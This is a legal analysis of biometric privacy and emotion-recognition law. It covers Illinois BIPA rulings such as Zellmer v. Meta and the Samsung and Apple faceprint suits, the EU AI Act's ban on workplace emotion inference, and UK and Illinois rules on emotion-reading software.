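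The judges upheld the ruling for Meta, which had been made without a trial, but they limited their conclusion to the evidence in this case, so a plaintiff with a good expert witness might do better against similar software. They did not decide whether Facebook had avoided "collecting" the signatures by deleting each one almost at once. Nothing in the opinion indicates that Facebook added the deletion step because of the Act, so the case is not evidence that the company redesigned its software in response to the law.

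### Does the list already settle the matter?

Zellmer's reading is stronger than the Ninth Circuit acknowledged. When legislators write that a term "means" certain things, the definition normally replaces the ordinary meaning. The legislators put "used to identify" in one definition and could have put it in the other. Earlier in 2024, two federal judges in Illinois had rejected an identification requirement in suits against the security company Brink's and the cosmetics company AS Beauty.

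The Ninth Circuit was also inconsistent about whether practical consequences matter. It treated Meta's practical difficulties as irrelevant when it decided that non-users are protected. But it then defended its reading of "identifier" partly by arguing that Meta would otherwise have to abandon key services or risk perpetual liability.

Legislators passed the Act because biometrics are "biologically unique to the individual" and people cannot replace them after a leak. Face measurements that fit thousands of people do not carry that risk. If every measurement of a face counted, an app that locates eyes only to draw cartoon glasses on them would need a written release from everyone in the frame. The identification requirement prevents this overreach.

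Ferrero thinks the court could have reached the same result from the list alone. By McCoy's account, a face signature contained no information about the shape of a face, so it was never a "scan of face geometry". Four days before *Zellmer*, a federal judge in Illinois used similar reasoning to dismiss a suit against the social media company X, which computed a code from each uploaded photo to find copies of the same picture. Comparing pictures this way does not require measuring anybody's face.

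Reading "geometry" as measured distances avoids adding an unwritten condition to the Act, but it could leave a larger gap in coverage. Modern face recognition software generally uses a trained neural network to turn a face into abstract numbers. These numbers can distinguish people very well without corresponding to the distance between the eyes or the length of the nose. Under that reading, the Act would not cover much of the technology that most threatens people's privacy, whereas an identification requirement would at least address that threat directly.

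### Who has to be able to identify the person?

Facebook used the same kind of face signature to suggest the names of people who had accounts. It could not name Zellmer, who had no account, because it had no template of him to compare with. Whether a signature can identify someone therefore depends partly on what other data the company holds. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the company itself must be able to identify the person, or whether it is enough that somebody could.

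In the lower-court rulings that Ferrero reviews, from the first year after *Zellmer*, judges all considered whether the company could identify the people whose faces it scanned. Delivery drivers sued Arlo, which sells home security cameras, for scanning their faces on doorsteps. The judge let the case continue because the drivers had alleged that Arlo could identify people from the scans. Users of Meta's face filters also met this requirement because they had given Meta usernames and other account details. But *Samsung Avoids BIPA Suit Over Photo Gallery Facial Recognition* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports that a judge dismissed a claim against Samsung because its software could recognise faces but not identify individuals.

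The Samsung judge relied on an earlier case about passport photos at CVS, a pharmacy chain. Customers complained that CVS had scanned their faces, but the judge in that case found that this was not enough, because they had not alleged that CVS could connect the scans to their identities. They amended the complaint to add that they had first typed their names, email addresses and phone numbers into a terminal in the shop. The judge then let the case go ahead, although the face scans were the same in both versions of the complaint.

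The collector's own ability to identify people seems the wrong test for whether the law applies. Legislators feared that biometric data would leak, and a thief may well have the names that the company lacks. Companies also pass data on. In a suit against the photo-sharing site Photobucket, the plaintiffs alleged that buyers acquired their biometric identifiers to develop generative AI. Under this test, a company that holds no names could sell face scans to one that does and owe nothing to the people in the photos.

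Ferrero proposes that the Act should apply if anyone could use the data to identify a unique individual. One objection is that a company cannot know what data strangers hold. Another is that the test would almost always cover detailed face scans, but this objection is weak because legislators listed such scans in the Act. The UK regulator similarly treats data good enough to single someone out as biometric, whatever the organisation plans to do with it.

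Proof will remain difficult under either test. The law firm Perkins Coie asks what a plaintiff must show to prove that a company could identify people if it has never chosen to. In the case about Meta's filters, the company said that its software only estimated where parts of a face were. The judge accepted that the evidence might later support this, but would not dismiss the case before anyone had examined the software.

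### Appeals and trials in 2026

The Seventh Circuit decided the Samsung appeal in August 2026 without settling the meaning of "identifier". Samsung's Gallery app makes a template of every face in a user's photos and groups pictures of the same person together. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated* (FindLaw), the judges assumed without deciding that these templates were biometric identifiers. They ruled on a different ground, holding that a company "possesses" or "collects" data only if it has some control over it. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the templates were stored anywhere but on their own phones, or that Samsung could open, change or use them.

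The judges compared Samsung to a company that sells a camera lucida, a prism that helps an artist trace a portrait. The artist captures the sitter's face, but the company never has the drawing. The comparison works well for a phone's owner, who can choose which photos to take. It works less well for the friends and passers-by in those photos, who are in Zellmer's position and have no chance to refuse. Still, templates stored on thousands of separate phones are harder to steal than one central database, so the ruling leaves a smaller gap in protection than it might appear to.

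Apple has had less success with a similar argument. Its Photos app makes "faceprints" and sorts pictures of people into an album, and Apple told the court that the album does not "know" anyone's actual identity, according to MLex's *Apple says BIPA does not apply to People album feature* (2025). The same judge had ruled in 2020 that the Act could apply to a face scan that could be used to identify someone, even if Apple did not use it that way.

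On 30 September 2026 the judge refused to end the case against Apple (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*). Whether faceprints are scans of face geometry and whether they can identify a person must still be decided on the evidence. Unlike the Samsung plaintiffs, Apple's users could point to data on the company's servers. Apple argued that it could not control encrypted faceprints it was unable to read, but the judge held that encryption does not stop Apple from controlling data it syncs to its own servers. Apple won only on the cropped images of faces, and the judge removed the group of users whose claim was based on them.

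Apple does not dispute that it published no retention policy for the feature and did not obtain written consent from users in Illinois, so the case depends almost entirely on what the Act covers. The plaintiffs estimate that as many as 6.5 million people could have claims. Even one recovery per person would total $6.5 billion to $32.5 billion, according to Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026), which gave the range before the judge removed that group.

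The Illinois Supreme Court could still overrule the federal courts on any of these questions, because federal judges can only predict how it would read an Illinois statute. Bott (2026), in *7th Circ. May Seek Ill. Justices' Input In Hyundai BIPA Row*, describes a February 2026 hearing about cameras inside Hyundai cars. The panel seemed to doubt that Hyundai controlled the data, but one judge suggested the state court might need to answer the question.

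Other cases depend on the exclusion for health care. Some judges had applied it to virtual try-on tools, which scan a shopper's face to show how glasses would look. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit revived a suit against the eyewear company Gunnar Optiks (AHLA, *Seventh Circuit Vacates Dismissal of Biometric Privacy Suit Against Eyewear Retailer*, 2026). It found that the company had not shown that the exclusion applied. Gunnar had not disputed that face geometry is a biometric identifier (Quarles, *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption*), so the court did not need to decide whether the company's scans could identify anyone.

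A shopper previewing glasses may therefore have a claim, while a nurse whose employer takes her fingerprint may not. In *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023), nurses had to scan their fingerprints to get medication. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the exclusion covers health workers' biometrics when an employer uses them for health care purposes. By one estimate that Ferrero cites, a tenth of the state's workforce lost protection. This is a clear gap, because the scans were meant to identify the nurses, who cannot replace their fingerprints.

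### The same data in other states

Texas, Washington, Colorado and California define biometric data differently. Suppose a photo app computes a face template from an uploaded picture and uses it to name the person, and an online exam company uses typing patterns to check who is taking a test. The table compares the four states with Illinois, using the wording Ferrero quotes for Washington, Colorado and California.

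| State | Test in the definition | Face template from a photo | Typing pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Closed list, including a "scan" of face geometry | Covered if it can identify someone, on the Ninth Circuit's reading | Not covered |
| Texas | Closed list, including a "record" of face geometry | Covered | Not covered |
| Washington (2017 law) | Measurements of "biological characteristics" used to identify a specific individual | Not covered | Probably not covered |
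| Colorado | Biometric data that "may be processed" to identify an individual uniquely | Covered | Covered if distinctive enough |
| California | Physiological, biological or behavioural characteristics used, or intended for use, to establish identity | Covered | Covered |

Washington's 2017 biometric law does not cover a face template made from a photograph, because it excludes photographs and any data generated from them, the same rule Shutterfly wanted in Illinois. A template made from a live scan could still be covered. Washington's 2023 law on consumer health data defines biometric data more broadly and includes typing patterns.

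Coverage also depends on the verbs in each definition. If a company stopped using its templates to identify people but kept them on a server, Colorado's definition would still cover them, because someone could process them for that purpose. California's would cover them only if the company intended to use them that way again. Washington's depends on actual use, so even templates from live scans could fall outside it once the company stopped using them to identify people.

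Where a state has no biometric privacy statute, people may try to rely on more general laws. *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026) reports on a suit over Familiar Faces, a face recognition feature for cameras made by Ring, Amazon's doorbell company. Amazon and Ring argue that the plaintiffs cannot use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers never authorised.

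### What companies have changed

The best-documented response to these laws is to withhold a feature or product. Meta removed some augmented reality features in Texas and Illinois in 2022, after privacy litigation there, and other companies have decided not to sell a product in Illinois. Ferrero cites news reports for both examples. If Meta's filters only estimated where the eyes and mouth were, as the company has said in court, users in the two states lost them for little gain in privacy.

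Companies have also moved the processing onto customers' own devices. The law firm Mayer Brown, which helped defend Meta against Zellmer, writes in *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) that businesses have explored such designs "for years" to reduce their legal risk. The firm names no particular product, and Samsung may have kept its templates on the phone for other reasons. This kind of redesign can also serve the Act's purpose, because a company that really has no access to the templates cannot sell them or lose them in a data breach.

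A service that compares faces only with the templates of consenting users, and immediately deletes every signature, might now also fall outside the Act. Mintz's *String Of Numbers Or Identifier* (2024) calls *Zellmer* a "plausible path forward" for companies that offer face matching. No court has yet approved that design in general, and a company using it would still have to prove that its own signatures cannot identify the strangers in its users' photos.

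## The EU ban on reading emotions at work and in schools

Software can guess how somebody feels by measuring their face or voice, without identifying them. Such software often falls outside Article 9(1) of the GDPR and, on the Ninth Circuit's reading, the Illinois Act, because both concern identifying people. The EU AI Act regulates emotion recognition directly and bans it at work and in schools.

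Suppose a call centre buys software that gives each employee a mood score every hour. As the European Commission interprets the Act, the ban covers the software if it works from a webcam, the employee's voice or the rhythm of her typing, but not if it works from what she writes in chats with customers. The scores could look the same in each case, and her manager could use them in the same way.

### The definition and the ban

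Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system meant to identify or infer people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. The Act has its own, wider definition of biometric data, which the Commission reads as including data that cannot identify anyone. *Recital 18* (Mishcon de Reya) lists emotions such as happiness, anger, contempt, satisfaction and amusement, and excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue.

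Article 5(1)(f) bans companies from placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Both the vendor and the call centre can therefore break the ban. Authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025, six months after it took effect. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives this figure for the newest bans in Article 5.

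The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) defines the two exceptions narrowly. The exception for therapeutic uses covers only certified medical devices. The safety exception covers only protecting life and health, so an employer cannot rely on it to prevent theft. General monitoring of stress, burnout or depression remains illegal. An employer may measure stress or concentration where a lapse would be dangerous, for instance among people handling hazardous chemicals, but may not use the results to judge their performance.

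### Where the biometric limit comes from

Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data or use the defined term "emotion recognition system". Read alone, it would cover a program that infers an employee's anger from her emails. The European Commission nevertheless limits the ban to biometric data "for consistency reasons", to give it a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition.

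There is some support for this in the European Commission's *Recital 44*, which reproduces the lawmakers' reasons for the ban. The recital begins with doubts about the science of inferring emotions in general. It then describes systems that use biometric data as intrusive and possibly discriminatory, and says "such systems" could harm people at work or in education, where power is unequal. But the sentence calling for a ban refers to systems intended "to detect the emotional state of individuals", without mentioning biometric data. The recital therefore supports a biometric limit only if that sentence is read together with the ones before it.

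The structure of the Act gives a better argument for limiting the ban to biometric data. The high-risk rules and the duty to inform people apply only to emotion recognition systems as Article 3(39) defines them. If the ban has the same biometric limit, the Act bans at work and in schools the same systems it treats as high-risk elsewhere. Without the limit, a company could not legally use a program that reads emotions from text on its staff, but no special emotion recognition rules would apply if it used the program on customers.

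The main argument against the Commission is that lawmakers had a defined term available and did not use it. The next ban in the list, on biometric categorisation, expressly concerns people categorised "based on their biometric data", so the drafters knew how to write the limit. A recital also cannot override an article. Finally, the Commission treats missing words inconsistently. It takes the absence of the GDPR's identification clause from the Act's definition of biometric data as a real difference between the two laws, yet it reads a biometric limit into Article 5(1)(f) that the article does not state.

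The Commission's reading is still probably the better one, because the structural argument is strong and courts tend to be cautious about extending a ban that carries heavy fines. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a one-page summary from Denmark's Agency for Digital Government, describes the ban with the same limit. But the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, and Italy's data protection authority has already cited the ban in a case about a text tool. A vendor that relies on the exclusion of text therefore takes some legal risk.

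### The call-centre tool

The table applies the Commission's reading to the call-centre tool, assuming that the company has no medical or safety reason for using it.

| Input | Scoring staff | Scoring customers |
|---|---|---|
| Webcam | Banned | High-risk, with a duty to inform |
| Voice | Banned | High-risk, with a duty to inform |
| Typing rhythm | Banned | High-risk, with a duty to inform |
| Chat text | Outside the ban, but probably high-risk if the company uses it to evaluate workers | No special rules on emotion recognition |

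These results depend on four distinctions, and each of them leaves some odd cases.

### Smiling and being happy

The ban allows software to detect that an employee is smiling, but not to infer that she is happy. Recital 18 excludes "the mere detection of readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements", such as a smile, a frown, a raised voice or a whisper, unless someone uses them to identify or infer emotions. The European Commission gives the example of a broadcaster that uses a device to count how often its news presenters smile at the camera. The ban does not apply because the device only counts smiles, but it would apply if the device inferred from a missing smile that a presenter was unhappy. The ban also covers a system that infers anger but labels it an "angry attitude".

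This distinction fits the lawmakers' doubts about the science. Detecting a smile is fairly easy, but inferring a feeling from it is doubtful. A vendor could leave that inference to the customer's managers. If the call centre replaced its mood score with a count of smiles per hour, a supervisor could still treat whoever smiled least as the least cheerful. The recital's condition might cover this if the company clearly collected the counts to judge mood. The broadcaster example doesn't help much, because it leaves out what the broadcaster does with its figures.

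A system that reports only a group's mood may still fall under the ban. The European Commission considers it illegal to monitor a team's emotional tone by inferring emotions from the voices and images in its video calls, even to prevent conflict. The ban doesn't cover software that measures the general noise and mood in a crowd without inferring anyone's emotions.

### Tired, stressed or bored

In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission describes two products that both track body posture, facial expressions, eye closures and gaze, but infer different things from them. One is a car system that detects when the driver is getting drowsy. It does not count as emotion recognition because fatigue is a physical state. The other measures whether people playing a video game are excited, angry or frustrated, which is emotion recognition and high-risk.

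In the call centre, a webcam tool that reports an employee as tired would be outside the ban, while one that reports her as bored would be illegal, though both might rely on the same drooping eyelids. Similarly, a university may track students' eyes during an online exam to see if they are looking at notes, but may not infer how interested they are in a lecture. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that pain and fatigue produce expressions that are easy to mistake for emotions, and that it is unclear whether detecting a mood counts as detecting an emotion.

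The ban does not cover detecting fatigue, which leaves a gap. Lawmakers gave the example of preventing accidents among pilots and drivers, but the wording excludes physical states in general, whatever the employer's reason for measuring them. A call centre where nobody is in danger could therefore score its staff on tiredness and hold the scores against them without breaching the ban, though the GDPR and employment law might stop it.

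A vendor could also try to relabel a boredom detector as a fatigue or safety tool, since the definition in Article 3(39) depends on a system's purpose. But the ban also covers use, so a call centre that used fatigue scores to find bored employees would break it even if the vendor had sold the system as a safety tool. The European Commission suggests in a footnote to its guidelines that, for a product going on the market, it is enough that the technology can infer emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum still considers it unclear how the ban applies to secondary functions, such as a meeting transcription tool that can also infer emotions.

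### Typing rhythm and written words

The European Commission treats typing rhythm as biometric data because it is a measurement of how someone moves, but it does not treat the meaning of the typed words as biometric data. It places all systems that infer emotions without biometric data outside the ban. Its example of permitted text analysis is harmless software that determines the style or tone of an article, but the exclusion also covers software that scans employees' messages for signs of distress.

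The ban covers software that infers an employee is stressed because she hits the keys harder than usual while typing a message, but not software that infers it because she wrote "I can't do this any more" in that message. Her employer could probably learn more from her words than from her keystrokes.

Phone calls are harder to classify. A vendor could convert each call into a transcript and infer the employee's mood only from the words, ignoring tone, pitch and volume. This seems to fall outside the ban under the Commission's logic, because the inference is based on language. But the software has to process the employee's voice to make the transcript, and the Commission's examples of emotion recognition do not include a transcribed call. Switching to transcripts would be one of the simpler ways for a vendor to redesign a voice-based product.

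The exclusion of text also matters outside work. According to the European Commission's draft, language-based AI companions are not specifically on the high-risk list, but a companion intended to infer emotions from voice or video calls could be high-risk. A companion that infers loneliness from months of typed conversation would not be an emotion recognition system.

### Employees and customers

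The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly enough to include shops, cars and virtual spaces, and the ban protects job applicants, trainees, volunteers and the self-employed as well as employees. In education, the ban covers public and private institutions at every level, including their admissions procedures. It applies to a language-learning app that reads emotions if a school requires students to use it, but not if someone chooses the app for herself.

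The ban does not cover customers. A call centre may analyse callers' voices for anger, for example to help its staff cope. The European Commission's draft classifies such a tool as high-risk, whether or not it is meant to identify the caller. Leaving customers out of the ban follows from the lawmakers' concern about unequal power, since customers, unlike employees, can usually hang up. That reasoning is weaker for someone phoning her bank to ask for more time to repay a loan.

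Reading customers' emotions can also affect employees. A manager could rank employees by how angry their callers sounded, and this would fall outside the ban because the system would not infer the employees' own emotions. Whether the system inferred her emotions or her callers' may matter little to an employee who loses a bonus because she was assigned to the complaints line.

Sometimes a system aimed at the public also records people at work, such as security guards at a football stadium. The European Commission accepts this if assessing the workers is not the system's main objective, but the operator must take measures to avoid screening them and make sure they face no negative consequences from it.

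The Commission also allows emotion recognition for training. A call centre may use it to train its own employees if the results are not shared with the human resources department and do not affect the employment relationship. Drama students may use it in role-play if it can't affect their grades. This is sensible because the conditions remove most of the risk from unequal power. But Article 5(1)(f) contains only the medical and safety exceptions, so a company that relies on the training exception depends entirely on the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

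### Does the ban cover intentions?

Article 3(39) covers "emotions or intentions", while Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The difference matters if the call centre's software analyses employees' faces in video meetings to predict who is about to resign. The Future of Privacy Forum, which gives a similar example, doubts that the ban includes intentions and notes that the Act never explains what intentions are. The law firm analysis *EU AI Act unpacked #25* (Freshfields, 2025) interprets the Commission's guidelines as including intentions in the ban.

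The guidelines interpret the ban as covering systems that identify or infer "emotions or intentions", as Freshfields says. The Dutch data protection authority also reads the ban this way. The Forum is right that the article leaves intentions out, but wrong that recital 44 does too. The recital mentions intentions in the same sentence as biometric data, so anyone who uses that sentence to limit the ban to biometric data has some reason to accept that the ban covers intentions too.

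The biometric limit narrows the ban, but adding intentions widens it, so a company could be fined for something the article doesn't mention. A court should therefore be more reluctant to accept that second addition.

The question may not arise often in practice, because many predictions about what people will do depend on how they seem to feel. One of the Commission's examples of emotion recognition is a system that infers that a student is furious and about to become violent. A vendor that predicts resignations from employees' faces would have trouble showing that its software does so without first inferring dissatisfaction.

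### Do the reasons for the ban apply to text?

In recital 44, lawmakers justified the ban by saying that the science is weak, people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, the systems are intrusive, and workers and students have less power than the institutions that monitor them.

The last reason applies just as much to text, because an employee has no more power over her employer when she types than when she speaks. *Teaching without emotions*, an analysis of the ban in education, argues that unequal power is the ban's main justification and that even the most accurate systems should stay illegal. If that is right, leaving text out of the ban is hard to justify.

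Differences between people and cultures also affect writing. Someone working in her second language may sound curt without being annoyed, and friends at work may insult each other in fun.

The scientific objection is harder to apply to text, because the research that the European Commission cites for it is about inferring emotions from facial movements. A message saying "I'm furious about this rota" is better evidence of anger than a frown. But most work messages don't state feelings outright, and a stress score based on routine messages about deliveries involves a lot of guesswork. If language models do detect tone accurately, the objection about power becomes stronger, because the employer learns more.

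The best reason for treating text differently is that reading emotions from it is less intrusive than reading them from faces and voices. People choose their words and can keep their feelings out of a message, but have much less control over their faces and voices. Even so, an employee who knows that software is scoring her chats for emotion has to watch every sentence she writes.

The narrow definition also has a good practical justification. Much ordinary software analyzes text, and without the biometric limit, the ban could cover an email assistant that warns an employee her draft sounds angry, or an office chatbot that detects her frustration and tries a different explanation. Neither tool gives her employer a mood score. Banning them would be serious overreach, and violations would carry the Act's highest fines.

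But lawmakers could have avoided that without leaving out all text, by covering text analysis only where the employer receives the results. The ban would then have covered the call centre's mood score but not the email assistant. In ordinary use, the term "emotion recognition" can include analysing text. *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, from the US privacy group EPIC, lists text among the sources that such systems analyse.

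### Duties that remain outside the ban

Outside work and education, emotion recognition systems that use biometric data are high-risk, and duties such as documentation and human oversight apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, the AI Act mainly requires a call centre that analyses emotion in customers' voices to tell them it does so.

The high-risk category is broad. The European Commission's draft includes in it a smart watch that infers its wearer's mood from her voice and heart rate, even if only she sees the results. The watch may be wrong about her, but it gives nobody power over her, so including it looks like mild overreach. By contrast, the emotion recognition rules impose no duties for software that analyzes customers' messages to detect when they are upset.

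Text tools aimed at staff may still be high-risk because they are used in employment. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems* lists employment and education among the Act's other high-risk areas. The employment category includes systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, whatever data they use. A chat-based mood score that influences promotions would probably qualify. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people also apply with or without biometric data.

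The GDPR applies to all four versions of the call-centre tool. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees from their voices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, although it treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, not special category data. The same general rules can apply to text. EU countries may also protect workers more strictly than the AI Act does.

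### Enforcement and redesign so far

The best-documented case about text is that of Myndoor, a start-up near Milan. Its plug-in for the workplace chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams estimates employees' stress from their messages. Employers buy it, and employees choose whether to switch it on. Once at least ten people are using it, the employer can receive a weekly report on their overall stress level.

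Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, formally warned Myndoor, a startup that makes a stress-detection plug-in for Slack, in its *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026). According to PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026), only one company had ever received a report, and it could not have identified the employees behind the figures. The Garante therefore found no violation and imposed no fine. But it warned that future customers might be able to work out who was stressed, and told Myndoor to prevent employers from accessing psychological data, even indirectly.

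The Garante cited Article 5(1)(f) in support, although the plug-in analyses text and uses no biometric data. The citation is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines. But the Garante based its warning on the GDPR, and the provisions it listed as likely to be violated come from the GDPR and Italy's data protection code, so the case is not a ruling that the ban covers text. Italian law already bars employers from collecting information about workers that is irrelevant to the job.

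During the investigation, in December 2025, Myndoor told the Garante that it had replaced directly identifiable data with anonymous user codes. This change addressed data protection concerns, and there is no sign that Myndoor chose text over voice to avoid the emotion recognition ban. The company described its purpose as "preventive medicine, diagnosis and assistance", but that description would not have exempted a voice-based version, because general stress monitoring does not count as a medical use under the Commission's guidelines.

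Public enforcement of the ban itself has been slow. A year after the AI Act's first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under them. In September 2026, Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) reported in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, including in telemarketing. The agency supervises several of the bans, so the announcement alone does not show that inspectors were looking for emotion recognition.

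There is also no solid evidence that vendors have switched from voice to text, or relabelled mood trackers as fatigue or safety tools. Some may not have changed their products at all. Scott (2026), in *EU AI Act Shock*, complains that vendors still offer call centres "agent wellbeing" dashboards that infer employees' emotions from their voices. If Scott is right, those vendors are selling a product that the ban plainly covers. But the article is an opinion piece in a trade publication, and weak evidence of how common such products are.

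## Emotion-reading software under UK guidance and US state law

The UK has no legal category for emotion recognition. Illinois and California have no general one either, though both have rules that cover it in particular settings. Suppose a call centre in Leeds buys software that gives each employee an hourly mood score. The EU bans such software when it works from a webcam or a voice. No UK law mentions it, so the call centre has to work out what general data protection law requires. In Chicago or Los Angeles, it would also have to look at employment law and, in one unusual case, the law on psychotherapy.

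### What the UK regulator has said

In October 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warned organisations about emotion analysis in general. In the ICO's *Immature biometric technologies could be discriminating against people* (2022), deputy commissioner Stephen Bonner said such systems "may not work yet, or indeed ever". He had yet to see one that met data protection requirements. According to Computer Weekly's *ICO warns against using biometrics for ‘emotional analysis’*, this was the regulator's first blanket warning that a technology was ineffective.

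The warning covered inputs including gaze, gait, heartbeats, skin moisture and "sentiment analysis". Sentiment analysis usually works on written words, so the warning seems to have covered text too. The ICO also called emotion analysis "far more risky" than using biometrics to identify or verify people, but UK law applies its strictest rules on biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone.

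The ICO promised guidance on biometrics for spring 2023, and Computer Weekly reported that the guidance would cover emotional analysis. The guidance it eventually published covers only biometric recognition. The law firm Wiggin wrote in its summary that a second part, on classification and categorisation, would start with a call for evidence in 2024.

The ICO addressed emotion-reading software again in its AI and biometrics strategy of June 2025. In *Our plan of action*, it promises to "set a high bar" for AI that infers "subjective traits, intentions or emotions" from physical or behavioural characteristics, and to monitor how organisations use it. In *Where we will focus*, it calls such systems "speculative" and considers the risk of bias particularly acute.

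A high bar implies that some uses could be lawful, a slightly more open position than Bonner took in 2022. The newer wording is also closer to the EU definition, since it includes intentions and is based on the body and behaviour. What an employee writes in a chat may not count as a "behavioural characteristic", so the promise may leave out some of the text tools that the 2022 warning covered.

Nobody yet knows how high the bar is. The ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) reported in March that draft guidance on automated decisions and profiling was still some months away. In June, Biometric Update's *UK ICO plans guidance to build public confidence in AI, biometrics deployments* said a code of practice and more guidance were expected over the following year.

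### When the stricter UK rules come back

The call-centre tool usually falls outside the special category rules for biometric data because it doesn't need to identify anyone. The employee has logged in, so the company already knows whose face is in front of the webcam. This changes if several employees share a microphone and the software learns to tell their voices apart so that it can give each person the right score.

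Wiggin's summary contrasts biometric data with the other special categories, which depend on what the information is about, whatever the organisation wants it for. Data about someone's health, including mental health, is one of those categories. A score of "irritated" is therefore ordinary personal data, but "showing signs of depression" is special category data, and the employer needs an Article 9 exception for it. The same protection applies whether the software infers depression from chat messages or from a face.

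It is harder to say whether "stressed" counts as special category data. In its general guidance on such data, the regulator considers whether an organisation intends to infer something about a protected characteristic, or to treat people differently because of it. A stress score used to refer employees to occupational health looks like health data. One used only to schedule their breaks might not be. A vendor's decision to rename its "burnout risk" score "low energy" should not help an employer who uses it to find people who are burning out.

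Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the classification has also affected how far employers can automate decisions. UK employers may now make fully automated significant decisions about people, provided they offer safeguards such as human review. Decisions that rely on special category data remain much more restricted. A company that let the software dismiss employees for low mood scores would face tighter limits if the scores revealed the employees' health.

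Even for an ordinary mood score, the call centre has to meet the general duties in the UK GDPR. It needs a legal basis, must tell its staff what it is doing and must treat them fairly. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate, which is difficult when the regulator suspects the software may never work. A determined regulator could probably stop most mood scoring at work on these grounds alone. But it would have to show what was wrong with each deployment, whereas an EU authority only has to show that the system infers emotions from biometric data at work and that no exception applies.

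### Would the planned UK law on police cameras cover emotions?

The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) asked whether a law on police facial recognition should extend to "inferential" technology, which analyses "the body and its movements" to infer, for example, someone's emotions or actions. One of its examples is a camera system at a known suicide hotspot that alerts the police when somebody repeatedly paces the area. The Home Office needed a separate category because the UK definition of biometric data requires unique identification, and the system can detect pacing without identifying the person.

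Software that inferred anger from a suspect's messages would fall outside that description because it wouldn't analyse the person's body. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, argued for a scope based on purpose and function, covering any policing tool that identifies people or infers information about them. That scope would include software that analyses text. Privacy International, a campaign group, listed inferential technologies among the uses it wanted the law to prohibit.

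The government responded to the consultation on 4 November 2026. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises a statute on "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies" for police and other public bodies. "Similar technologies" could well include emotion inference, because the consultation had the same phrase in its title and included questions about inferential tools under that phrase. But the accompanying announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026), does not mention emotions.

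The wording of the Police Reform Bill will determine whether it covers emotion inference. In mid-November, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, was still waiting to see the bill. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked who would judge whether each technology is effective and acceptable. He considers it essential that Parliament can add technologies later. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government wants systems to rest on "sound science". If the bill covers emotion inference and keeps that condition, police forces may struggle to meet it.

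The Leeds call centre is unlikely to be affected either way. The government plans a separate code for private companies that use facial recognition to tackle crime. A company using software to check whether its staff are cheerful would stay under the UK GDPR.

### Illinois bans it in therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025), in force since 1 August 2025, has a simpler ban on emotion inference than the EU's. A licensed therapist may not allow artificial intelligence to "detect emotions or mental states". The ban does not mention biometric data, so it applies equally to a client's face on a video call, voice and emails. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

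The ban covers only licensed professionals, such as psychologists, social workers and counsellors, and the Illinois General Assembly excluded physicians from the definition. Psychiatrists are physicians, so they could apparently use software that psychologists could not. Read literally, the exclusion would also stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, because the Act reserves therapy for "licensed professionals". Legislators are very unlikely to have intended that, and a court would probably reject the literal reading.

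The Act also exempts self-help materials that are open to the public and "do not purport to offer" therapy. A mood-tracking app may therefore detect its users' emotions if it makes no therapeutic claims. This is a gap if the concern is unreliable software being used to assess vulnerable people. A company could try to exploit it by describing a therapy product as self-help.

The Act also overreaches in places. Therapists may use AI to prepare their notes, with the client's written consent if the session is recorded or transcribed. A note that the client said she felt hopeless presumably just records her words, but a note that she seemed anxious comes closer to detecting a mental state. The Act doesn't define "detect", so therapists have to guess which notes are allowed. The Act also appears to prohibit a tool that scans clients' messages for suicidal language and prompts the therapist to read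 them, even if the client consents. EU law does almost the reverse, exempting medical uses from its workplace ban.

### Illinois rules on hiring and employment

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, applies to employers who ask job applicants to record video interviews and use AI to analyse them. Before the interview, the employer must tell applicants about the AI, explain "how the artificial intelligence works" and what general types of characteristics it uses, and obtain their consent. The Act does not mention emotions, but it covers a score for enthusiasm because the score comes from a recorded interview, whether the software relies on the applicant's smile, tone or choice of words. It does not cover typed interviews or anything the employer analyses after hiring the applicant.

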